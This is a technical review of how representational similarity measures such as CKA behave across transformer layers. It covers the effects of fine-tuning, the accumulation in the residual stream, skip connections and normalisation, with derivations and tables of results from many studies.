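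The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, on both measures. In some of those runs, the training setup made a positive slope likely in advance. One of the five training conditions, which accounts for a fifth of the runs, froze the bottom half of the layers. Another gave each layer a learning rate 5% lower than the layer above, so the lowest layer in a 12-layer model had little more than half the learning rate of the highest. But the slopes were also positive in a third condition, which used the same learning rate for every layer.

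How sharply the change concentrates in the final layer depends mostly on the architecture. That layer's share of the total was 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m and 98% in GPT-2 (the paper's introduction gives 42% for BERT-base and 99% for GPT-2). The total is the sum of the seven values of $1 - \text{CKA}$. Each value compares everything the two models have accumulated up to that depth, so a layer's share does not measure how much of the change fine-tuning made in that layer. GPT-2's 98% means that $1 - \text{CKA}$ was more than 200 times as large at the output as at 90% of the depth. When a jump is that steep, it is necessary to check where the states were recorded as well as how the model was trained. If a study records a pre-norm model's last state after the final normalisation and the others before it, that difference alone would produce a jump.

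The slope also tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the pretraining objective. In BERT-base, it averaged 0.26 for continued masked-word prediction and 0.53 for SimCSE, a contrastive method. Billa measured the distance between objectives before any training, using the gradients each one produces at the last layer. This distance correlated positively with the slope in eight of nine models.

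### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Billa's objectives do not include instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these models because the instruction-tuned versions were tuned only on example answers, without reinforcement learning. For each dataset, they took 1,000 texts and averaged the activations over each text's tokens to get one row of the activation matrix.

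In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. That is still a high score, although the paper calls the drop sharp. The distance between the two models' average vectors changed more visibly, from below 1 through most of the layers to above 12 at the end. CKA cannot detect such a shift because centring removes it. But the activations also become much larger in the last layers, so the same relative shift would produce a larger distance there.

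*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger drop in similarity using token-level CKA. Across four models fine-tuned on individual tasks, the lowest scores, between 0.7 and 0.9, were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

Whether fine-tuning appears to have changed a model's late layers can depend on the input text. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. They represented each text by its last token's vector and measured how much its ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models. Layers at the same depth matched well throughout the network on ordinary web text, but the late layers matched much less on prompts that test instruction-following.

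The results also depend on whether the tuned model wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped tokens by features such as how unpredictable the incoming token was, and compared each group's average activations in an 80-layer base model and its instruction-tuned version. When the tuned model read text it had not generated, the averages pointed in broadly the same directions as in the base model, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all features but one, but every cosine was negative when it processed its own output. Most comparisons run both models on a fixed dataset, so they miss this difference.

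### Source and target tokens in translation

The clearest case of two groups of tokens leading to opposite conclusions comes from translation. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fully fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, each on millions of sentence pairs in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They separately averaged the activations over the source sentence and over the translation, then computed linear CKA for each. The scores below are for the four models that translate from English.

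| Comparison | Tokens | Layer 35 | Layer 36 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and fine-tuned model | English source | 0.78–0.80 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Original model and fine-tuned model | Translation | 0.85–0.88 | 0.15–0.29 |
| Fine-tuned models for different languages | English source | 0.98 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Fine-tuned models for different languages | Translation | 0.69–0.89 | 0.10–0.25 |

On the English source, the four fine-tuned models had moved away from the original but stayed close to one another. On the translation, they were still fairly similar at layer 35 but had little in common at layer 36, the last layer. The paper also reports an average over layers 28 to 36, which is 0.80 between fine-tuned models on the translation side and obscures the drop at layer 36. Models that translate *into* English, and so share an output language, stayed at 0.78 to 0.89 even at layer 36.

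Gain and colleagues wanted to explain why merging such models often fails. Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. For translation into English, the best merged model averaged 22.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, against 32.6 for the specialised models. For translation out of English, it averaged 3.6 against 18.2. The CKA scores fit this asymmetry, and restoring the upper layers from the model for the right target language improved the translations, so the conflict is plausibly in the late layers. But the last hidden state determines the next word almost directly, and models that write Hindi and Tamil must predict different words. Their last states would therefore differ somewhat wherever in the network the models had learned to translate.

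### LoRA, reinforcement learning and noisy data

The late-layer pattern persists when only small added matrices are trained. LoRA was one of Billa's five conditions, and for BERT-base on masked-word prediction the slope hardly varied across the five (0.259, with a standard deviation of 0.004). *SliceFine* (2025) varied the rank of the trained update from 1 to 7. On two paraphrase tasks, CKA with the pretrained model stayed high even at the last layer. On sentiment and grammaticality tasks, the upper layers moved further from the pretrained model as the rank grew. The late-layer change therefore depends on both the task and how tightly the training method constrains the update.

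*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found a somewhat different pattern after using LoRA to turn an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The drift was concentrated in the middle and final layers. The paper attributes this to those layers being close to the output that produces the reward. A penalty for moving away from the base model reduced the drift, but the model that drifted least did not perform best.

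Reinforcement learning may change representations much less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models trained by the two methods to similar accuracy on a new task. It measured their similarity to the base model on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs using CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56. The paper does not break the scores down by layer, so they are not evidence for or against the late-layer pattern.

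The gap may have more to do with the training answers than with the algorithm. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the model itself produces, which keeps it near its earlier behaviour. For a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct supervised labels that were as close as possible to the base model's own predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting of an old task than reinforcement learning did. They measured forgetting, not representational similarity, so this explanation for the 0.56 is an inference.

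Errors in the training data also mainly affect late layers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on corrupted data, so neither is a base model. It covers GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation, with 1,000 test examples per task. It uses full fine-tuning for GPT-2 and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision, for the other two. Wrong labels lowered CKA more than typing or grammar errors did. Early layers usually stayed more similar than late ones, except for Qwen2 on translation.

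The paper uses CKA and centred cosine similarity, which subtracts the average vector before comparing each example's activations in the two models. Both measures fell. Rotation alone would have left CKA near 1, so noise did more than rotate the representation. These results don't show whether it rearranged the examples or merely stretched or shrank some directions.

Unusually, this study reports how similar two models are when only the random seed differs. CKA between models trained on clean data never fell below 0.89, while the noise conditions gave values of 0.11 to 0.42, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. But representations also changed on examples where the prediction did not. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% of labels flipped, last-layer CKA was 0.26 on examples whose predicted label changed and only 0.61 on those whose predicted label stayed the same.

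### Can the results be compared?

The layer-wise studies all record the complete state that a layer passes on, rather than the layer's own contribution to it. They differ in almost every other methodological choice.

| Study | Models compared | One row is | Inputs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Base and classifier; two classifiers | CLS vector | Validation data of the task | CKA |
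| Billa | Base and fine-tuned | Average over a text | 290 mathematical and relational texts | CKA, Procrustes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned | Average over a text | 1,000 texts from each of several benchmarks | CKA, cosine, shift of the mean |
| Wolfram and Schein | Base and instruction-tuned | Last token | 2,048 web texts; instruction prompts | Neighbour overlap |
| Gain and colleagues | Original and fine-tuned; two fine-tuned | Average over source or translation | Translation pairs | CKA |
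| Shenfeld and colleagues | Base and fine-tuned | One vector per paragraph | Wikipedia | CKNNA |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Clean-trained and noise-trained | One vector per example | Test data of the task | CKA, centred cosine |

With some caution, we can compare where the lowest score occurs across these studies, and their agreement on late layers despite different methods makes the pattern more credible. We can't compare the scores themselves. For example, the 0.94 from reinforcement learning and the 0.94 at the end of OLMo 2 come from different measures on different texts, so they would reflect the same amount of change only by coincidence.

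### Why late layers might differ most

Phang and colleagues infer that later layers encode a representation suited to the task, while earlier ones keep the pretrained representation. Zhao and colleagues propose that new information overwrites old features in the top layers and combines with prior knowledge in the middle ones. Both accounts are possible, but they go well beyond the scores, since CKA would also be lowest in the final layers for simpler reasons.

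If a model gives different answers after fine-tuning but keeps the same output layer, its final vectors must have changed, though no particular middle layer has to. Change in the late layers is therefore almost a requirement for successful fine-tuning, wherever the model computes the new answer.

Changes also accumulate. Write $u_k$ for the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, the difference between the fine-tuned and the base stream after layer $l$ is

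$$h_l^{\text{tuned}} - h_l^{\text{base}} = \big(h_0^{\text{tuned}} - h_0^{\text{base}}\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(u_k^{\text{tuned}} - u_k^{\text{base}}\big)$$

Suppose the embeddings stay fixed and fine-tuning changes every layer's update by the same amount, in unrelated directions. The squared length of the difference between the two models' residual streams then grows in proportion to the layer number $l$, so it is four times as large after layer 32 as after layer 8, even though both layers changed equally. This difference lowers CKA less when the residual stream itself grows faster, because the part the two models share raises the score. A researcher could test whether layer 32 itself changed by giving its base and fine-tuned versions the same input vectors and comparing their updates.

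A third possibility is that late layers receive larger weight changes because they are closer to the loss, the error signal that drives training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 themselves, the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Billa tested this explanation directly. After every training step, an "equal-step" control rescaled each layer's weight change to 0.1% of the size of its weights, while keeping its direction. These are the Procrustes slopes for models that simply continued their pretraining task:

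| Model | Standard training | Equal-step control |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Unequal weight changes could thus explain the whole pattern in Pythia-160m but very little of it in BERT. The Pythia result did not hold for the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which had a slope of 0.265 under the control. With the contrastive method SimCSE, the slope vanished or turned negative in all four GPT-style models. Billa interprets a slope that remains under the control as evidence of depth structure in the model itself. But the control equalises only the weight changes and does not remove accumulation, which would produce a positive slope on its own.

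Training only some of the layers is a more direct way to test where a model can learn a task, and the results do not consistently favour the late layers. Zhao and colleagues put LoRA matrices in one fifth of the layers at a time. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, LoRA in a fifth away from both ends reached 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 28% for LoRA in all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, LoRA in the top fifth alone reached 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. Billa unfroze BERT-base from the top down to find how many layers had to be trained to bring the loss within 5% of full fine-tuning. Predicting whether one sentence follows another required training only the top layer, masked-word prediction required the top six, and SimCSE required all twelve, although the representations had changed most in the last layers in every case.

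## Why does the residual stream make layers look alike?

Neighbouring layers of a transformer look alike mainly because each layer's output still contains its input. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so the streams after layers 30 and 31 share the embedding and the first thirty updates. Their CKA would be about 0.97 even if the updates had nothing in common. In trained language models the updates also resemble one another, which raises the scores further. High scores between neighbouring layers are therefore normal and give little information about how much either layer contributes.

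### What addition alone produces

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, a paper from September 2026, calculate the CKA that two layers would have if every layer contributed something unrelated to the rest. Let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix, across inputs, of the stream after layer $i$. After a later layer $j$, the stream is

$$h_j = h_i + u_{i+1} + \dots + u_j$$

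Suppose the later updates are uncorrelated with $h_i$. The covariance between $h_i$ and $h_j$ is then just $\Sigma_i$, because the added terms contribute nothing to it. Putting this into the formula for CKA gives

$$\text{CKA}(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\|\Sigma_i\|_F^2}{\|\Sigma_i\|_F\,\|\Sigma_j\|_F} = \frac{\|\Sigma_i\|_F}{\|\Sigma_j\|_F}$$

Gahtan and colleagues also assume that the stream starts from zero and that all updates are uncorrelated with each other and have the same covariance $\Sigma$. The covariances of uncorrelated updates add up, so $\Sigma_i = i\Sigma$ and

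$$\text{CKA}(h_i, h_j) = \frac{i}{j}$$

For layers 30 and 31 this is $30/31 \approx 0.97$, while CKA between their two updates is 0. A 32-layer model of this kind would have the following scores:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Layer 8 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Layer 16 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
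| Layer 24 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Layer 32 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Every layer in this model adds the same amount of new material, but a heat map of this table would show a bright block of late layers. Layers 24 and 32 have a similarity of 0.75, while layers 1 and 8, which are about as far apart, have a similarity of 0.13. A reader could mistake this difference for evidence that the early layers transform the input rapidly and the late ones only refine the result.

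The $i/j$ pattern requires the variance of the stream to grow by a fixed amount per layer. Kim and colleagues found that growth is roughly linear in models that normalise both the input and the output of each module, but exponential in ordinary pre-norm models. If the covariance grew by 10% per layer, the score would be $1/1.1$, or 0.91, for every pair of neighbouring layers and 0.39 for layers ten apart. A large embedding raises the scores because all layers share it.

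"Uncorrelated" is also a demanding condition, because perpendicular updates can still be correlated. Two layers could write the same fact about the input, such as its language, in perpendicular directions. The cosine similarity between their updates would be 0, but CKA would be 1 because both updates separate the inputs in the same way.

Even weak correlations between updates can make the streams much more similar. Suppose 10% of each update's variance comes from a component that all layers add in the same direction, and the rest is unrelated across layers. CKA between any two updates is then only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. But the variance of the shared component grows with the square of the number of layers, while the variance of the rest grows linearly. The shared component therefore raises CKA between the streams after layers 16 and 32 from 0.50 to 0.82.

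### The same arithmetic after fine-tuning

Gahtan and colleagues do not apply their result to pairs of models, but the arithmetic carries over. The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements. Write the fine-tuned state at some layer as the base state plus a change, and suppose the change is uncorrelated with the base state and has $\varepsilon^2$ times its covariance. Then

$$\text{CKA}(h^{\text{base}}, h^{\text{tuned}}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

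$\varepsilon$ is the size of the change relative to the state. A change 10% as large as the state gives a CKA of 0.99, and one 30% as large still gives 0.92. The score falls to 0.5 only when the change is as large as the state. A CKA of 0.98 allows a change 14% as large as the state, and a CKA of 0.94, the value at the last layer of the largest OLMo 2 model, allows one 25% as large.

The score can understate a change even more if the change lies in directions where the base state hardly varies. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a change that lies entirely in such directions and whose covariance matrix has the same Frobenius norm gives a CKA of 0.996.

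Suppose fine-tuning replaces layer 20's update with an unrelated one and leaves every other update alone. In the model with equal updates, the original and fine-tuned streams share 19 of 20 updates at layer 20 and 31 of 32 at layer 32. Even though layer 20's update is completely different, CKA falls only to $(19/20)^2 = 0.90$ at that layer, its lowest value, and recovers to $(31/32)^2 = 0.94$ by layer 32. In a real model, the altered stream would also change the updates of later layers, so the score might not recover.

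If fine-tuning instead changes every layer's update by 30%, in unrelated directions, CKA is 0.92 at every depth, because the change and the stream grow at the same rate. If the stream also includes an embedding that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, CKA declines with depth. When the embedding has ten times the variance of one update, CKA falls from 0.99 at layer 1 to 0.94 at layer 32, even though fine-tuning changed all layers equally.

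### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues condense a whole within-model heat map into one number, the effective depth. They first average CKA over all pairs of layers that are $k$ layers apart and call the result $\hat\varrho(k)$. For a model with $L$ layers, the effective depth is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\,\hat\varrho(k)}$$

The form comes from time-series statistics, where a similar expression converts a run of correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones. There are $L-k$ pairs of layers at distance $k$, so $(L-k)\,\hat\varrho(k)$ is the sum of their scores. The factor 2 counts both halves of the heat map, and the separate $L$ is its diagonal of ones. The denominator is therefore the sum of all $L^2$ entries, and the formula reduces to

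$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j}\text{CKA}(h_i, h_j)} = \frac{1}{\text{average entry of the heat map}}$$

If all layers have a CKA of 1 with each other, the average CKA is 1 and so is the effective depth. If different layers have a CKA of 0, only the diagonal contributes to the average, and the effective depth is $L$.

The $i/j$ result supplies a reference value between these extremes. For a given $j$, the scores $i/j$ with all earlier layers add up to $(j-1)/2$. Summing over $j$ gives $L(L-1)/4$. Both halves of the table and its diagonal together come to $L(L-1)/2 + L = L(L+1)/2$, so

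$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This reference value is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 however deep the model is. A model in which every layer adds something new would therefore score only slightly above 1.5, so an effective depth of 1.5 doesn't mean that only one or two layers contribute. Dividing by $L$, as the paper often does, makes the score easier to misread, because the reference becomes 0.06 for 32 layers and 0.03 for 64, which looks as if the model used only a few percent of its depth.

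Gahtan and colleagues checked the measure on synthetic data with 32 layers. When they made the states orthogonal across layers, $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ was 0.996. When they made only the updates orthogonal and summed them, the ratio was between 0.031 and 0.056, depending on the updates' size.

### Sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues measured effective depth in sixteen language models with 6 to 64 layers. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and averaged the activations over each passage's tokens. Fifteen models had an effective depth 21% to 44% below the reference. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, was 18% above the reference but fell below it with each of the paper's controls for very large activations.

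If the updates in a 32-layer model were equal in size and uncorrelated, CKA between neighbouring layers would average 0.90. The measured averages were 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.99 for OLMo-2-7B, so the residual streams at neighbouring layers of these models are more alike than addition alone would make them.

To find the reason, the paper compares each model with two further references. One keeps the embedding and the measured size of each layer's updates but assumes that the updates are uncorrelated. The other also includes how similar the updates are, on average, at each distance between layers. The paper reports percentage gaps, from which one can calculate the reference values:

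| Model | Measured effective depth | Equal, uncorrelated updates | Measured sizes, uncorrelated updates | Measured sizes and update similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.34 | 1.85 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.53 | 1.94 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.48 | 1.94 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.14 | 1.94 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.15 | 1.94 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.29 | 1.96 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

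Neither the embedding nor the unequal sizes of the updates can explain the low values. Accounting for both raises the reference for most models, and the measured values for all sixteen, including Gemma, are below it. Also accounting for the similarity between updates lowers the reference below the measured value in every model. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated updates largely explain the gap. They do explain why the measured values are below the earlier reference. But this last reference is close to the minimum of 1 for nearly every model, while the measured values range from 1.07 to 2.29, so it doesn't explain why Llama's streams vary more than OLMo's.

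Networks with random weights also have a low effective depth. In the paper's nine comparisons of a trained model with an untrained version of the same architecture, $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ never differed by more than 0.018. For OLMo-2-13B, both values were 0.029. High scores throughout a heat map are therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything, or that training has made some layers redundant.

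But the claim that trained and random models are in "the same low range" depends partly on the division by $L$. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, the trained model's value of 0.045 corresponds to an effective depth of 1.08, and the random model's 0.063 to 1.51. The trained model is 44% below the reference, and the random one only about 21%. Training lowered effective depth in the Qwen3.5 models and OLMo-2-1B but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B. In all seven architectures tested with five random initialisations, the trained value lay outside the range of the random ones.

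During training, the gap to the reference also changes differently across model families. In OLMo 2, it was already about 40% at the first checkpoints available after the start of training and stayed there through trillions of tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, it shrank from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion.

For three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ differed by at most 0.002. Gahtan and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning leaves the geometry of the residual stream largely unchanged, but the measure is a poor test of that because it compares each model only with itself. Two models can have the same effective depth without sharing any representations, as the trained and random versions of OLMo-2-13B show.

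Effective depth is also insensitive to changes in a few layers. In a 32-layer model, the last layer accounts for 63 of the 1,024 entries in the heat map. If the last layer's CKA with every other layer of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 0.1, $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ would change by about 0.0004. A near-zero difference in effective depth between base and fine-tuned models is therefore compatible with the late-layer changes seen when the two are compared directly.

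### Networks with missing or weakened skip connections

Kornblith and colleagues observed the effect of skip connections on CKA in 2019, when they compared all layers of a 62-layer ResNet, a convolutional image network with skip connections. Activations recorded just after a skip connection resembled others recorded at such points, even many layers apart, but did not resemble activations from inside the blocks, before the skip connection rejoined. A heat map that includes both kinds of recording point therefore shows a grid pattern that reflects where the researcher recorded activations.

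Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* that vision transformers had much more uniform similarity heat maps than ResNets. When they trained new vision transformers without the skip connections in one block, layers before that block had very little similarity to layers after it. High similarity between early and late layers thus depended on an unbroken chain of skip connections. Performance depended on it much less, falling by only 4% when the affected block was in the middle of the network.

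Raghu and colleagues also found that the influence of the skip connection varies by token. In the first half of the network, the CLS token's vector came mostly through the skip connections, while the patch tokens received large updates. In the second half, the pattern reversed. Separate heat maps of CLS vectors and patch vectors can therefore show the main changes in opposite halves of the same model.

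Skip connections can also keep the later layers of two separate models similar if their early layers are similar, even when the blocks in between compute different things. Li, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient*, compared an ordinary 110-layer ResNet with a spiking version, whose units send only zeros and ones. CKA between corresponding layers fell inside each block and returned to nearly 1 each time the skip connection rejoined.

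But removing skip connections did not always make layers less alike. When Li and colleagues removed them from one stage of a three-stage spiking ResNet, that stage no longer resembled the one before it, but the layers within it became uniformly similar.

The similarity between layers also depends on how the network combines a skip connection with the residual stream. *All are Worth Words* (2022) studied image-generating transformers with extra, long skip connections from early to late blocks. Neighbouring blocks had similar representations when the network added the long connection to the stream or had no long connection. Their similarity was low when the network concatenated the two vectors and applied a learned linear map. Such a map can remix or discard the old content, so the stream is no longer a running sum.

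Gahtan and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on language models. They trained a 12-layer GPT-style model to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time and multiplied the carried vector by a factor $\gamma$ before each addition. Since each layer makes two additions, $\gamma = 0.75$ carries 56% of the incoming vector through a layer.

| $\gamma$ | CKA of neighbouring layers | $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ | Validation loss after 5,000 steps |
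|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.094 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.092 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.124 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.268 | 3.35 |

A model that predicts characters only from how common each one is gets a loss of 3.35, so the two models with the weakest skip connections had learned almost nothing. The model in the first row had a loss of 3.46 because it had overfitted by step 5,000, after reaching its best loss of 1.56 at step 1,500.

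Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the skip connection is a cause of low effective depth and that raising effective depth can conflict with successful training. The first conclusion seems right, since effective depth was higher at $\gamma \le 0.5$ from the start, before training could fail. But at $\gamma = 0.75$, the stream carried over from earlier layers is not enough to explain the scores. If the updates were uncorrelated with the incoming stream, neighbouring layers would have a CKA of about $0.75^4 = 0.32$ once the embedding had faded. The measured value was 0.95, so the updates must have arranged the inputs much as the stream already did. This is plausible because each layer computes its update from that stream.

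Skip connections also keep the coordinates of successive layers aligned. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, found that plain cosine similarity and CKA followed the same trend across the layers of a vision transformer. Rotating a layer's input lowers cosine similarity but leaves CKA unchanged, so the agreement suggests that there is little rotation between layers.

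One experiment tested whether skip connections are responsible by comparing two nine-layer MLPs trained to recognise handwritten digits, one with skip connections and one without. Each layer was compared with the final layer using CKA and cosine similarity, and the final classifier was also applied directly to each layer's activations. With skip connections, CKA rose with the classifier's accuracy. Without them, CKA could be high while accuracy and cosine similarity were low.

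Jiang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to rotation. If they are right, the earlier layers may have held the information the classifier needed, but in coordinates it could not use. In that case, CKA failed to predict whether a fixed classifier could use a layer's output, which is different from whether the layer contained that information.

### Comparing updates instead of states

If the shared part of the stream keeps scores high, the obvious remedy is to remove it and compare the updates $u_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, show how much difference this can make. They measured how well the best linear map can predict one layer's state from the previous one:

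$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|_F^2$$

Here $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the centred activation matrices of neighbouring layers, scaled to unit norm. Unlike the Procrustes measure, which allows only rotations, this score allows any linear map $A$. The score was about 0.99 in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. It fell considerably when the researchers predicted the update instead of the whole state.

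The skip connection explains the first result. A map that copies $X$ already predicts everything except the update. If the update is uncorrelated with $X$ and 10% as large, the score is at least $1/(1 + 0.1^2) = 0.99$, however nonlinear the layer's computation is. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers' contributions were small relative to the stream. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) extends the linearity score, with and without the residual part, to models that process images as well as text.

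Razzhigaev and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on four tasks. The linearity score for updates rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.38.

Updates can also reveal differences between models whose states look alike. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets trained on the same images, some using class labels and others by matching altered copies of the same image. Beyond the first few layers, the blocks' internal activations differed substantially between the two groups, while the states after the skip connections remained similar until the last few layers. The paper describes this as learning similar representations by dissimilar means.

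The residual stream and the update added to it can also differ sharply within a single model. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared the output of each attention module in several vision transformers with the vector that bypassed the module. In a model trained on labelled images and one trained on image captions, the output and the bypassing vector were similar in early layers but became very different after a certain depth.

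In language models, however, comparing updates does not always lead to low scores. For six models, Gahtan and colleagues computed CKA between the updates of neighbouring layers:

| Model | CKA of neighbouring states | CKA of neighbouring updates | Size of update relative to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
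| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The updates are less similar than the states, but still clearly related. CKA ignores rotation, so neighbouring layers can have similar updates under CKA without adding the same vector. The cosine between updates can show whether they do.

Comparing updates can also mislead, because CKA ignores their overall size. If fine-tuning changes an update that is 1% as large as the stream, CKA between the old and new updates may be near 0 even though later layers receive almost the same input. A comparison of updates should therefore report their size relative to the stream.

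An update alone also doesn't show what the layer did to the existing content. Suppose one layer doubles a feature in the stream and another erases it. Both updates contain the same feature with opposite signs, so the CKA between them is 1, but the resulting states are very different. Later layers receive only the state, not the separate update.

### High similarity and idle layers

A layer can contribute as much as earlier layers even when the CKA between its input and output is 0.99. In the $i/j$ model, this CKA is 0.50 for layer 2 and 0.97 for layer 32, so ranking layers by similarity would make layer 32 look nearly idle. Yet both layers add an update of the same size, and each accounts for $1/32$ of the variance of the final state. Layer 32 scores higher only because more updates had accumulated before it.

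A small update can also change which word the model predicts. Suppose the stream before the last layer has length 100 and slightly favours one next word over another. An update of length 1 in the direction that separates the two words can make the other word the prediction. If updates of this size are uncorrelated with the stream and their covariance is proportional to the stream's, CKA between the layer's input and output is $1/(1 + 0.01^2)$, or about 0.9999.

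A layer that adds nothing would score 1, which looks the same as 0.9999 in most published heat maps. Gahtan and colleagues likewise warn against reading low effective depth as a count of unused layers, because updates can be meaningful even when the states that later layers receive remain highly correlated. Finding out whether a layer is unused requires removing its update and measuring how the output changes, as pruning experiments do.

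## How do normalisation layers and very large activations affect the scores?

Normalisation layers can change CKA considerably because they bring all tokens' vectors to a similar length. In the residual stream, the first token's vector is often hundreds of times longer than the others and can determine almost the whole score. This vector makes two layers look more alike if it dominates both, and less alike if it dominates only one. Before interpreting a score, researchers should check whether it stays similar after dropping the first token, equalising the lengths of the tokens' vectors, and removing the largest direction.

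### What normalising does to the Gram matrix

RMSNorm divides each token's vector by that vector's own root mean square. Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$, $s_i$ its root mean square, and $\Gamma$ a diagonal matrix that holds the gains. Normalising changes the entry of the Gram matrix for tokens $i$ and $j$ from $x_i^\top x_j$ to

$$K_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \Gamma^2 x_j}{s_i s_j}$$

If all gains are 1, RMSNorm multiplies the Gram matrix entry for vectors $i$ and $j$ by $1/(s_i s_j)$, where $s_i$ is the root mean square of vector $i$. Scaling all entries by the same factor doesn't change CKA, but this factor differs from pair to pair, so the score can change. Each new entry is $d$ times the cosine between the two vectors, where $d$ is their dimension, so linear CKA after RMSNorm is the same as CKA with a cosine kernel before it. LayerNorm also subtracts each vector's mean, which turns the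 cosine into a correlation.

Suppose an activation matrix has 1,000 tokens as its rows, one with length 300 and the others with length 1. The diagonal of the Gram matrix holds squared lengths, so the long token's entry is 90,000 times larger than any other diagonal entry and makes up 99% of the total squared length. If two layers share this token but place the other 999 in unrelated directions, all perpendicular to the long vector, their CKA is still above 0.9998. After normalisation, all the diagonal entries are equal, so the long token makes up only a thousandth of the total squared length and the score depends on the other 999.

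A normalisation layer's gains change the score by giving some coordinates more weight. If a coordinate's gain doubles in both layers, its variance quadruples in each, and a match along it counts 16 times as much.

When a researcher averages token vectors, normalising each one first limits the influence of any vector with a large norm. Normalising only the average doesn't limit that influence, because the large vector has already shaped the result.

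### Base and fine-tuned models at a normalisation layer

In a normalisation layer, the gains are the only learned parameters that affect CKA at the output, because CKA's centring removes LayerNorm's shifts. If fine-tuning leaves the gains frozen, as LoRA normally does, the layer computes the same function in the base and fine-tuned models, up to a shift. Any difference CKA measures between the layer's outputs must then come from its inputs, and nearly identical residual streams usually produce nearly identical outputs.

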